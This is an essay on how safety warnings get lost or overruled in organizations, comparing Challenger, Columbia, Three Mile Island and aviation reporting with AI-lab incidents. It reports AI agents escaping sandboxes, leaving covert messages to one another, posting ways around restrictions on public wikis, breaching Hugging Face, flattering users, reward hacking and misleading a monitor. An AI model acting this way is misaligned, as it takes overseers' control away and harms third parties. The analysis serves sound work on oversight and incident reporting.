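Letters suit broad worries that many people share, and their wording has to satisfy all the signers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, criticized *Pacing the Frontier* for understating the danger. thezvi thought stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures. A single transcript is a poor subject for a letter, because only a few people have seen it and its contents are confidential. But a team can still have everyone who has read the transcript write down how worried they are before discussing it, so that nobody's answer can depend on how calm the others look.

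### How pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation has a reporting system designed for people who fear the consequences of reporting. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance to approach Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

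The Federal Aviation Administration set up a safety reporting program in 1975. Many pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others.

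Reporters give their names and contact details, so the system is confidential but not anonymous. NASA's analysts read each report and can call with questions. They then return the identifying part of the form to the reporter, with a stamp proving when it arrived, and remove names and other revealing details from the record. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. NASA also publishes the anonymized reports in a searchable database.

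Reporting also brings limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record it, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the license if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no FAA finding of a violation in the previous five years, and must have sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it. Reports about accidents and crimes are also not confidential, and NASA passes them to the authorities.

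The immunity gives pilots a selfish reason to report, which partly offsets the personal burden of speaking up. They have the most reason to report mistakes that might get them into trouble, such as flying at the wrong altitude, so NASA cannot use the database to measure how often each kind of problem occurs. The database is more useful for identifying hazards.

An AI lab could copy part of NASA's reporting system by promising not to discipline anyone who, within ten days, reports an honest mistake such as leaving a sandbox open. The promise should be part of the employment contract, because a voluntary policy may be hard to enforce. It would also need to bind the lab as an employer. NASA's system does not bind employers, so an airline can still discipline a pilot whom the FAA has spared.

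Confidentiality would be harder for a lab to copy. Thousands of pilots might have made the same mistake, but perhaps only five people have read a given transcript, and any of their managers could guess who reported it. Removing the model's name and the experiment's details would protect the researcher but could leave too little to investigate. The reports might also contain trade secrets, or weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, so a lab could not publish them as freely as NASA does.

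A shared system run by an outside body would solve some of these problems. If several labs sent it their reports, it could combine them before publishing general warnings, and a lab could learn that another company's model had escaped through a weakness its own sandbox also had. AIWI already runs a smaller service, Third Opinion, which lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. Neither would be fast enough when a model is already misbehaving. A researcher should then call whoever can pause the run before filling in a form, just as a pilot who sees smoke in the cabin tells air traffic control first and writes to NASA after landing.

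## How managers weigh a concern that has no numbers behind it

Managers often have to weigh a qualitative flag, a concern based on a researcher's judgment rather than on measurement, against test scores that look fine. OpenAI's managers faced this choice in April 2025 and went with the scores. A week later, the company published a detailed account of why that was a mistake.

### The GPT-4o update

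GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI updated the model's personality every few months. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked each new version. Offline evaluations scored the model on fixed sets of questions about math, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm by malicious users. In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version, and the company looked at how they rated and used it.

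OpenAI's internal experts also spent a long time talking to each model before launch, in what the company called "vibe checks." They were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. They were supposed to catch problems that the other tests might miss, and the company relied partly on their taste.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many versions of the April update and narrowed them to a handful. In A/B tests, users preferred answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then ran the vibe check. A team member told the reporters that HH had felt off. It was too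 eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly, a fault AI researchers call sycophancy.

OpenAI describes the concern more vaguely, writing that some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem there but never named it in the formal review. The wording matters because a manager can have someone test whether a model flatters people too much, but can do very little with a report that it feels slightly off.

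The managers then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers," as OpenAI put it. They launched it on April 24 and 25. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

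That version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot annoying. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in math, science and coding. Although OpenAI had admitted its mistake, it gave these measured gains more weight than a fault it could not yet measure.

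OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call." It promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a launch, and to act on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It did not say how many testers would have to object, or how strongly.

### What the good scores were worth

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, was more sympathetic. He estimated that a lab checks hundreds of signals before a release, and in this case nearly all of them supported launching. AI researchers are good at raising benchmark scores, so they trust what they can measure. "Relying on qualitative judgments feels risky!" he wrote. A manager who delays a launch over a hunch also has to explain the decision to everyone who worked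 on the update.

The number of good scores matters less than whether the problem the testers suspected would have lowered any of them. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. High scores in math and coding therefore had almost no bearing on the testers' concern.

Because people tend to like flattery, the update's win in the A/B test should have made OpenAI's managers slightly more worried, but they took it as reassurance. Suppose 60 percent of sound updates win their A/B test and 80 percent of overly flattering ones do. If a manager initially sees a 10 percent chance that an update is too flattering, a win should raise that to about 13 percent.

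The update's training had a similar weakness. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. The A/B test also counted those ratings, so behavior the new reward had encouraged was likely to score well.

A manager can avoid this trap by asking, for each good score, whether it would be different if the concern were correct. Besides launching the update or withholding it, OpenAI could have delayed it to finish a rough sycophancy test, since work on such tests was already under way. A short delay can be worthwhile even if the testers are usually wrong, because it makes sense to act on weaker evidence when checking takes little effort and missing a real problem does a lot of harm.

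Even a concern backed by numbers may not get a response. OpenAI's safety researchers worked with a team at MIT on a month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. They suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea made no progress for months. The study could not prove that heavy use caused the harm, but suggesting a break requires much less proof than canceling a launch.

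### The night before Challenger

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, faced a harsher demand for numbers on January 27, 1986. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident took testimony from most of the people involved. Each booster was built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. Thiokol expected the O-rings to be at about 29°F when Challenger lifted off the next morning. On the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, they were at 53°F, and hot gas blew past the main O-ring in two joints.

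Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had inspected those joints and found grease that was "black just like coal." He thought the cold had made the rubber too stiff to seal in time, and compared the stiff rubber to a brick being pushed into a crack instead of a sponge. In a bench test, an O-ring that lost contact with the metal took 2.4 seconds to regain it at 75°F and more than ten minutes at 50°F. In flight, it had to seal within a fraction of a second. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F.

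Some data pointed the other way. Gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, although Boisjoly said the grease on that flight was less black and covered a smaller area. Four motors fired on the ground at 47 to 52°F had not leaked. A small test device had not leaked at 30°F either, but Boisjoly explains in *Telecon Meeting* that the device was a solid block of metal that could not flex as a real joint did. He could say only that the cold was "away from goodness." NASA asked him several times to quantify his concern, and he said he could not and that he had been trying to get more data since October.

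George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, argued that the shuttle had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joints, and that Thiokol was trying to create one on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. One engineer, Arnie Thompson, sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both gave up when nobody responded. Jerry Mason, the senior executive in the room, told Bob Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives then voted without the engineers and recommended the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

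Lund changed his mind because the engineers could not prove that the joint would fail. NASA normally made Thiokol prove that its rockets were ready to fly, but that evening, he later said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He didn't notice the reversal until days afterward.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that such proof was impossible. Five of the six joints held, so no engineer could have proved that all of them would fail. A launch can be far too dangerous even when nobody can prove that it will end in disaster. If each joint had a one-in-six chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure would be about 67 percent (1 − (5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.67), yet anyone who predicted that a particular joint would fail would usually be wrong.

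Mulloy told Thiokol that its data were inconclusive. Boisjoly thought that this alone should have stopped the launch under NASA's own rules, since inconclusive data cannot show that a rocket is safe. Hardy, however, testified that the discussion was much like those before many earlier flights, and that anyone who wanted to speak could do so. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at NASA's urging, against its engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer."

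OpenAI's managers put their testers in a similar position, although far less was at stake. They treated launching as the default and asked whether the testers had enough evidence to stop it. If they had instead asked for evidence that the new personality was acceptable, they would have found that no test measured sycophancy.

### Whether the engineers could have argued better

In *Visual Explanations*, Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, put much of the blame for the Challenger launch on the engineers who had warned against it. They had shown NASA 13 charts, but the charts gave temperatures for only two of the 24 earlier flights, and one of those was the 75°F flight that seemed to contradict them. Tufte plotted O-ring damage against temperature for all the flights, which showed that damage increased as the temperature fell. He argued that nobody would have dared to launch after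 seeing this graph.

Tufte's criticism is partly unfair. The engineers had tried to get those temperatures but did not have most of them. In his graph, Tufte also mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, and he scored overall damage to the O-rings, whereas the engineers feared that cold O-rings would not seal at all. The engineers had less than an hour to prepare their charts, while Tufte knew which graph to draw because investigators had already found the cause. But he was right that their case was weak as they presented it. They based the 53°F limit largely on one flight, so NASA could respond by citing another flight.

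Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, may have had a better argument. He understood that the motor was qualified only for temperatures between 40 and 90°F, and could not see how NASA could accept a recommendation to fly below 40. He did not have to estimate the chance of failure, because it was up to NASA to justify going outside the tested range. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine," since so much propellant would barely cool in a few hours of extreme cold. He had this exchange with NASA's officials while Thiokol's executives were off the line making their decision.

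A tester at an AI lab can argue in the same way. A manager who hears only that a model "feels off" is likely to ask for data the tester doesn't have. The tester can instead say, "The Model Spec tells us to avoid flattery, this version flatters me constantly, and none of our tests measures it." The concern is still qualitative, but the manager now has to fill the gap in testing or accept it.

### How damage came to seem normal

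The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the launch was a disastrous mistake and not misconduct. Her account differs from the explanation that managers under schedule pressure knew the launch was dangerous and gambled. She called the process behind the mistake the normalization of deviance, which Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* defines as the way departures from norms, such as safety protocols, become ingrained in an organization.

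On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, hot gas wore away 0.053 inches of one O-ring. Engineers blamed a defect in the putty that protected the joint, fixed it and kept flying. When later flights damaged O-rings, engineers compared the damage with what they had already seen and treated a smaller amount as within their experience. After worse damage in 1985, NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. By then NASA no longer logged O-ring erosion as an anomaly. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, although the original design had not allowed for any.

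Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes Vaughan's conclusion that "engineers and managers together developed a definition of the situation" that let them carry on. In Vaughan's account, people at NASA sincerely believed the risk was acceptable, unlike gamblers, who know the odds and accept them. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan describes the opposing view as the "amoral calculator" model, in which a firm breaks rules when it expects to gain more than it loses. Heavier penalties might deter such a firm, but they would do little to prevent another accident when people think they are following the rules. It would help more to compare each result with the original standard instead of the previous result, and to ask someone who has not watched the standard loosen.

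Vaughan's critics object that NASA chose to keep flying with a joint it knew was faulty when it had safer alternatives. Some of Thiokol's engineers also voiced concern and frustration throughout 1985, so not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. Her account explains well why NASA's managers found the engineers' evidence unremarkable, but pressure from Thiokol's main customer better explains why the company's executives dropped a recommendation they had supported an hour earlier.

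NASA made much the same mistake in 2003. During Columbia's launch in January, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights without causing a disaster. Engineers asked for military images of the wing in orbit, which might have shown the extent of the damage. Managers did not pursue the requests, partly because nobody had shown that the images were necessary, but the engineers could hardly show this without seeing the damage. Columbia broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven people on board. It is uncertain whether the images would have led to a rescue. A few days later Ron Dittemore, the shuttle program manager, held up a piece of foam of about the same size and discounted it as a probable cause. "We were comfortable with it," he said. Vaughan thinks Dittemore's predecessors could have said the same about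 the O-rings. She later wrote a chapter of the official accident report, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited*.

### When OpenAI withdrew a model

In 2026, OpenAI's managers acted on a problem that their tests had missed. A long-running internal model got out of its sandbox to submit its work on GitHub. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. In another incident, it tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve, and it kept trying after a security check blocked it. OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use because of incidents like these. An employee known online as roon wrote that the company had taken down "a well loved system" and slowed its own progress somewhat by doing so.

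OpenAI does not say who or what first noticed the behavior, so it is unclear whether anyone had to persuade a skeptical manager. Persuading one would still have been easier than with GPT-4o. The managers had no score for this behavior, but they had logs of what the model did, so they did not have to trust anyone's taste. The model had also ignored an explicit instruction. Because it was not publicly available, OpenAI could withdraw it without taking it away from customers. The decision shows that OpenAI will act without a failed test, but it is weak evidence that the company would now act on a tester's unease.

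Before bringing the model back, OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the weeks after the model returned.

The blogger thezvi praised the pause but objected that OpenAI had gone back to using a model that would still try to get around its limits. "We have become numb to all this," he wrote, a complaint similar to Vaughan's about NASA. OpenAI had added monitoring and also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks. But if staff judge the next model's escape attempts only by whether they are worse than this one's, they will repeat the comparison that made O-ring damage seem acceptable.

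### The flags that came to nothing

GPT-4o and Challenger are weak evidence that managers should listen to their experts, because both cases are famous for the experts having been right. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had felt that an earlier update was off, or what happened when they did, and no AI lab appears to have published such a count. Lambert writes that weird models are common and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with one, so testers may have had doubts about many versions that turned out to be fine.

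The Challenger inquiry has the same limitation. If Hardy was right that NASA had held similar discussions before many earlier flights, managers had probably overruled other objections without harm, and no presidential inquiry examined those cases. Some of those objections may still have been reasonable, since a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster would usually have returned safely.

An invented example shows why the count matters. Suppose two teams of testers each review 100 updates, of which five have a serious fault.

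| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty updates flagged (of 5) | 4 | 4 |
| Sound updates flagged (of 95) | 5 | 60 |
| Share of flags that were right | 44% | 6% |

Both teams warned the managers before each of the four faulty launches. But a flag from Team A raises the chance of a serious fault from 5 percent to 44 percent, which could justify holding back a launch, while a flag from Team B raises it only to about 6 percent. If a 6 percent chance justifies extra checks, a 5 percent chance probably does too, so the managers should run those checks on every update.

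To find out which kind of team it has, a lab would need to record every tester's opinion of every version, including versions that worried nobody. Before they see the test scores or hear from each other, testers should write down what seems wrong and how likely they think a serious problem is. The lab should also decide in advance what counts as a serious problem, and someone who has not seen the testers' opinions should then judge whether one occurred. Otherwise, people may remember a vague complaint about tone as a warning about sycophancy.

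If managers block a launch because of a concern, the concern becomes harder to check, because they never learn whether the model would have caused trouble among millions of users. But a lab can keep the blocked version and test it later, whereas NASA could not fly the same mission twice. Once OpenAI had a good test for sycophancy, for example, it could have run the test on every earlier version of GPT-4o it had kept and compared the results with what the testers had written. Including versions that never launched would also provide more cases to compare. At five major updates a year, a lab would need 20 years to collect 100 launches, but engineers build many candidates for each launch.

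In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). If investigators obtain them, the records could show whether anyone explicitly warned about sycophancy before the April launch. To judge how reliable such warnings usually are, investigators would also need to see what testers wrote about updates that caused no trouble.

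## How a known warning fails to reach the people who can act

OpenAI's managers launched the flattering version of GPT-4o knowing that some testers were uneasy about it. In July 2026, by contrast, a warning did not reach the company's security leaders. Some staff had already seen AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools, leaving each other messages that nobody had authorized. The security leaders did not know about the messages when they dealt with the agents' first break-in, and testing resumed two days later. Within a week, the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

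### Who at OpenAI knew what

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. The company ran its agents in sandboxes meant to keep most of them apart, but all the agents could reach Artifactory, which supplied their software packages. On May 12, during a training run, an agent missing a file left a note there asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Others found notes like this and began writing their own, which turned Artifactory into a message board. By May 26, agents had also used Artifactory to get onto the internet without permission.

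Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say which team this was or what it did next.

On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

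The agents were so active that Artifactory crashed late on July 4. The next day, responders opened a security incident and found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. The rebuild also happened to erase the agents' message board, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know the board existed or see why the agents' communication mattered. WIRED reported that Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, later wrote, "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point."

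Hacking tests resumed on July 7. By the next day the agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board, and from July 11 to 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an unknown attacker had breached it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on July 19, and its staff connected that activity to the breach on July 20.

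| Date | Who knew | What they knew | What followed | Days before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team | An agent was using a message board, and agents had reached the internet | Unpublished | 46 |
| June 27 | On-call responders | Agents in a hacking test were using the board and moving through the network | They advised that the run could continue | 14 |
| July 5 | Leaders of the security response | Agents had taken control of Artifactory | Staff rebuilt it, and tests resumed on July 7 | 6 |

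OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads the reasoning models write as they work, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been useful, but employees had seen the message board more than six weeks before. An earlier alert helps only if the person who receives it understands it and can act on it.

The delay also affected the internal research model that did most of the hacking, which was still in training while the message board and internet access were available. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that unauthorized communication and attempts to probe the agents' surroundings for ways to cheat became more common over a training run that contributed to this model. Training then reinforced the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to try similar methods in July. If someone had escalated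 the message board in May, OpenAI could have changed the training as well as the sandbox.

It is less clear that an earlier report would have prevented the breach. After the July 5 incident, OpenAI closed the weaknesses it knew about, and the agents found another within days. Closing them in May might only have led the agents to a different weakness sooner. But leaders who knew that agents were cooperating to get around restrictions would have had a strong reason to keep the tests off until someone was reading the transcripts.

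### What OpenAI has not explained

The most important unknown is why the team that saw the message board in May did not pursue it further. Its members may have told a manager who dismissed the concern. They may have seen the board as reward hacking, a common problem in which a model gets a high score by unintended means, or assumed that whoever ran Artifactory already knew. A lab would fix each of these problems differently, so outsiders cannot learn much from the case without knowing which one occurred. When WIRED asked, a spokesperson repeated that, in hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier.

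OpenAI has not explained the June 27 advice either. ExploitGym tests whether a model can hack, so a responder may have expected to see hacking and taken the alert as harmless, even though the agents were attacking OpenAI's own network instead of the practice target. The company does not say whether the on-call staff could have stopped the run themselves, or whether the people who responded on July 5 saw what the on-call staff had found.

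Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several signs. Missing a sign and failing to act on it are different mistakes. The responders in June had noticed the message board, since they described it accurately.

An outside review could have filled these gaps, but OpenAI limited its scope. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, examined only July 7 to 13, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. All three chances to stop the agents had passed by then. The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and counted some 70,000 messages from 1,200 agents. The public therefore knows almost nothing about why the employees acted as they did, though it knows a great deal about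 the agents' reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the company's report contains essentially no reasoning from its employees.

What the May team should have done depends partly on which notes it saw. A request for a missing file gives little cause for alarm. But The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Reuters report that one agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to bypass internal restrictions. If the team had read notes like that, its failure to get a response from the company's leaders would be much harder to excuse.

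### The wiki and the "research question"

OpenAI's agents were also leaving messages on other people's websites. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 of their posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the agents used the site to share answers to timed research tasks and ways to escape their sandboxes. They posted under more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher."

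The first post went up on the wiki on May 24, two days before agents first reached the internet through Artifactory. A moderator noticed the posts in June and started deleting them. On June 21, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site as a person would, and the posts stopped the next day. Someone at the company had probably found the agents and stopped them, although the timing alone does not prove it. Five days later, the on-call staff let a different group of agents, which used a different message board, continue. Nothing published indicates that the staff had heard about the wiki.

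OpenAI acknowledged what it calls the wiki incident in September, a day after the researchers published their report. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with Hugging Face. A spokesperson said the legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

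OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question," to be discussed in publications such as system cards, the documents released with a model that describe its tests. How a company classifies a problem largely determines who hears about it and how soon. A security incident goes to on-call responders, who try to contain it, and the company then warns anyone affected. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach this way, contacting Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and telling the public the day after.

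A research finding goes to people who want to understand it. They may prefer to let the behavior continue so that they can collect more examples, and their deadline is the next publication. The moderator who was deleting thousands of posts was unlikely to read a system card months later and learn where the posts came from.

Treating misbehavior in training as a research matter makes sense in most cases, because models often cheat on tasks without affecting anyone outside the company, and calling responders every time would risk alarm fatigue. It stopped making sense once the agents were writing on other people's websites. A lab could adopt a simple rule that staff tell the security team whenever a model has acted on a system it had no permission to use, even if the behavior is also worth studying.

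European rules have a similar gap. The Next Web points out that OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A dormant wiki full of strange posts does not clearly fit either category. According to its *Research and releases*, OpenAI has since published a framework for reporting misalignment, with six initial reports.

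Ranking incidents by harm can also obscure what they show about a model. After Reuters reported that agents had used ten more websites, including a teacher's chemistry site, OpenAI told ITPro that it was prioritizing incidents with severe effects on third parties (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). That is the right order for notifying victims, but an agent that posts a harmless message on a chemistry site may have the same tendency as one that helps attack a company. Someone therefore needs to read the minor cases for signs of what the model might do next.

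### The incidents in Anthropic's old transcripts

At Anthropic, by contrast, the evidence was in the company's records, but apparently nobody there had understood it. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorized access to real systems, and disclosed them on July 30, 2026. A setup mistake had connected the tests to the internet, although the instructions told the models they had no internet access.

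The search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on AI agents for the search, and they overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff found the set in August because METR, an outside organization, had asked for records and someone had to work out which ones existed. The incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unrecognized since January, about seven months.

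Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2 percent) that the scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

This result is reassuring about only one type of problem. The initial scan would have missed a model that misbehaved without leaving signs of internet access, and finding the four known incidents again is weak evidence that the search would catch unfamiliar ones. Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the three incidents from July and found that they would have missed the most worrying one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site. The model had kept writing that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to the same conclusion.

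Anthropic also changed how it classified the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, since the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence that the targets were real, and it now calls the incidents misalignment. A warning about an operational failure would probably go to whoever sets up the tests, while a warning about misalignment would go to the people who train the model and decide whether to release it. Companies often have to choose a label before they know the cause, so telling both groups at the start is safer.

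### The memos before Three Mile Island

A case from the nuclear industry shows that a warning can fail even when the person who gives it understands the danger and proposes a remedy. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose its cooling water. A gauge seemed to show that there was plenty of water, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps. About half of the reactor's core melted. President Carter's commission on the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been a fairly insignificant incident if the operators had left the pumps on.

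Operators at another plant had made the same mistake 18 months earlier. On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The same kind of gauge misled the operators there, and they shut off the emergency pumps. But the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and they discovered the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was not damaged.

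Joseph Kelly, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer who had looked into the event, wrote to seven colleagues on November 1, 1977. He suggested giving customers clearer instructions about when operators could turn off the pumps, and asked for comments. Only Frank Walters, who worked in the department that served customers, replied. He thought the Davis-Besse operators had followed their training. Operators learned to avoid filling the system completely with water, because that would leave no cushion of steam to absorb changes in pressure.

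In February 1978, Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, wrote a much stronger memo. He warned that the same mistake at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel, and he called for prompt action. A week later he revised his proposed instructions after discussing them with the customer service department, and he seems to have thought this settled the matter.

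The department still worried about filling the system with water. In August, one of its managers, Donald Hallman, sent the question to Bruce Karrasch, who ran another engineering group. Karrasch took it for a routine request, and Hallman did not get a proper answer for months. The valve stuck at Three Mile Island 13 months after Dunn's memo, and Babcock & Wilcox sent its customers new instructions only in the days after the accident.

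Nobody at the company had rejected Dunn's warning. Walters and Hallman had a reasonable technical question that an engineer could probably have answered in a few days. But the instructions were on hold until someone answered it, and nobody with the authority to send them was also responsible for getting it answered. The company could have sent temporary instructions while it checked, just as a lab can pause a run while someone investigates.

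In January 1978, an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, pointed out that operators might make this kind of mistake, but the agency did not tell the power companies. The operators at Three Mile Island therefore had no warning from either organization that knew about the danger.

### How ordinary work hides a warning

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into accidents and found that warnings had often existed for years. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he called these years the incubation period, when events that conflict with people's beliefs about what is dangerous build up but nobody notices them or puts them together. Eventually one event, such as a stuck valve, makes the problem obvious to everyone. By this account, the Hugging Face breach had been incubating since at least May, and the Three Mile Island accident since at least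 September 1977.

Turner described several reasons people fail to put the evidence together, including decoys, which are well-defined problems that draw attention away from more dangerous ones. OpenAI's response on July 5 closely fits this description. The team quickly dealt with a crashed service, stolen administrator access and a known security flaw. Fixing these problems could easily have felt like ending the danger, but the agents were still willing to work together and break rules to finish their tasks.

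Organizations also discount warnings from outsiders. In 1966, a heap of coal mine waste slid onto a school in the Welsh village of Aberfan, killing 144 people, most of them children. Three years earlier, the local council had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school. The wiki's moderator likewise saw the agents' posts before most people at OpenAI did, but an outsider who finds thousands of strange posts has no obvious person to call at an AI company.

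Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who studied the Challenger launch, used the term "structural secrecy" to describe how information can fail to reach people in an organization even when no one hides it. Specialists divide up the work and use terms that others do not understand, and managers rely on short summaries because they cannot read everything. Each of these habits is useful, but together they prevent people from learning what their colleagues know. Her better-known idea, the normalization of deviance, is about how people interpret evidence they do have.

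On the night before the Challenger launch, for example, Thiokol's engineers objected, but Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the senior NASA officials who approved the launch, never learned of it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters, considered the matter resolved at his level once Thiokol's executives changed their recommendation. In Vaughan's account, he was following NASA's normal practice for what to report upward. The officials above him therefore received a summary that the boosters were ready, without the argument that had led to it.

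Something similar may have happened at OpenAI after June 27. Once the on-call staff decided the run could continue, they could reasonably have marked the alert resolved, and the team that took over on July 5 would have had little reason to open it. A lab can make this less likely by having responders search the previous month's closed alerts involving the same system. It also helps if whoever closes an alert records what remains unexplained, such as why agents in separate sandboxes were writing to each other.

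Both theories come from studying disasters, so they cannot show how often scattered information is harmless. Structural explanations can also understate individual responsibility, as they would if Reuters is right that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks and kept it secret.

### Where the warnings stopped

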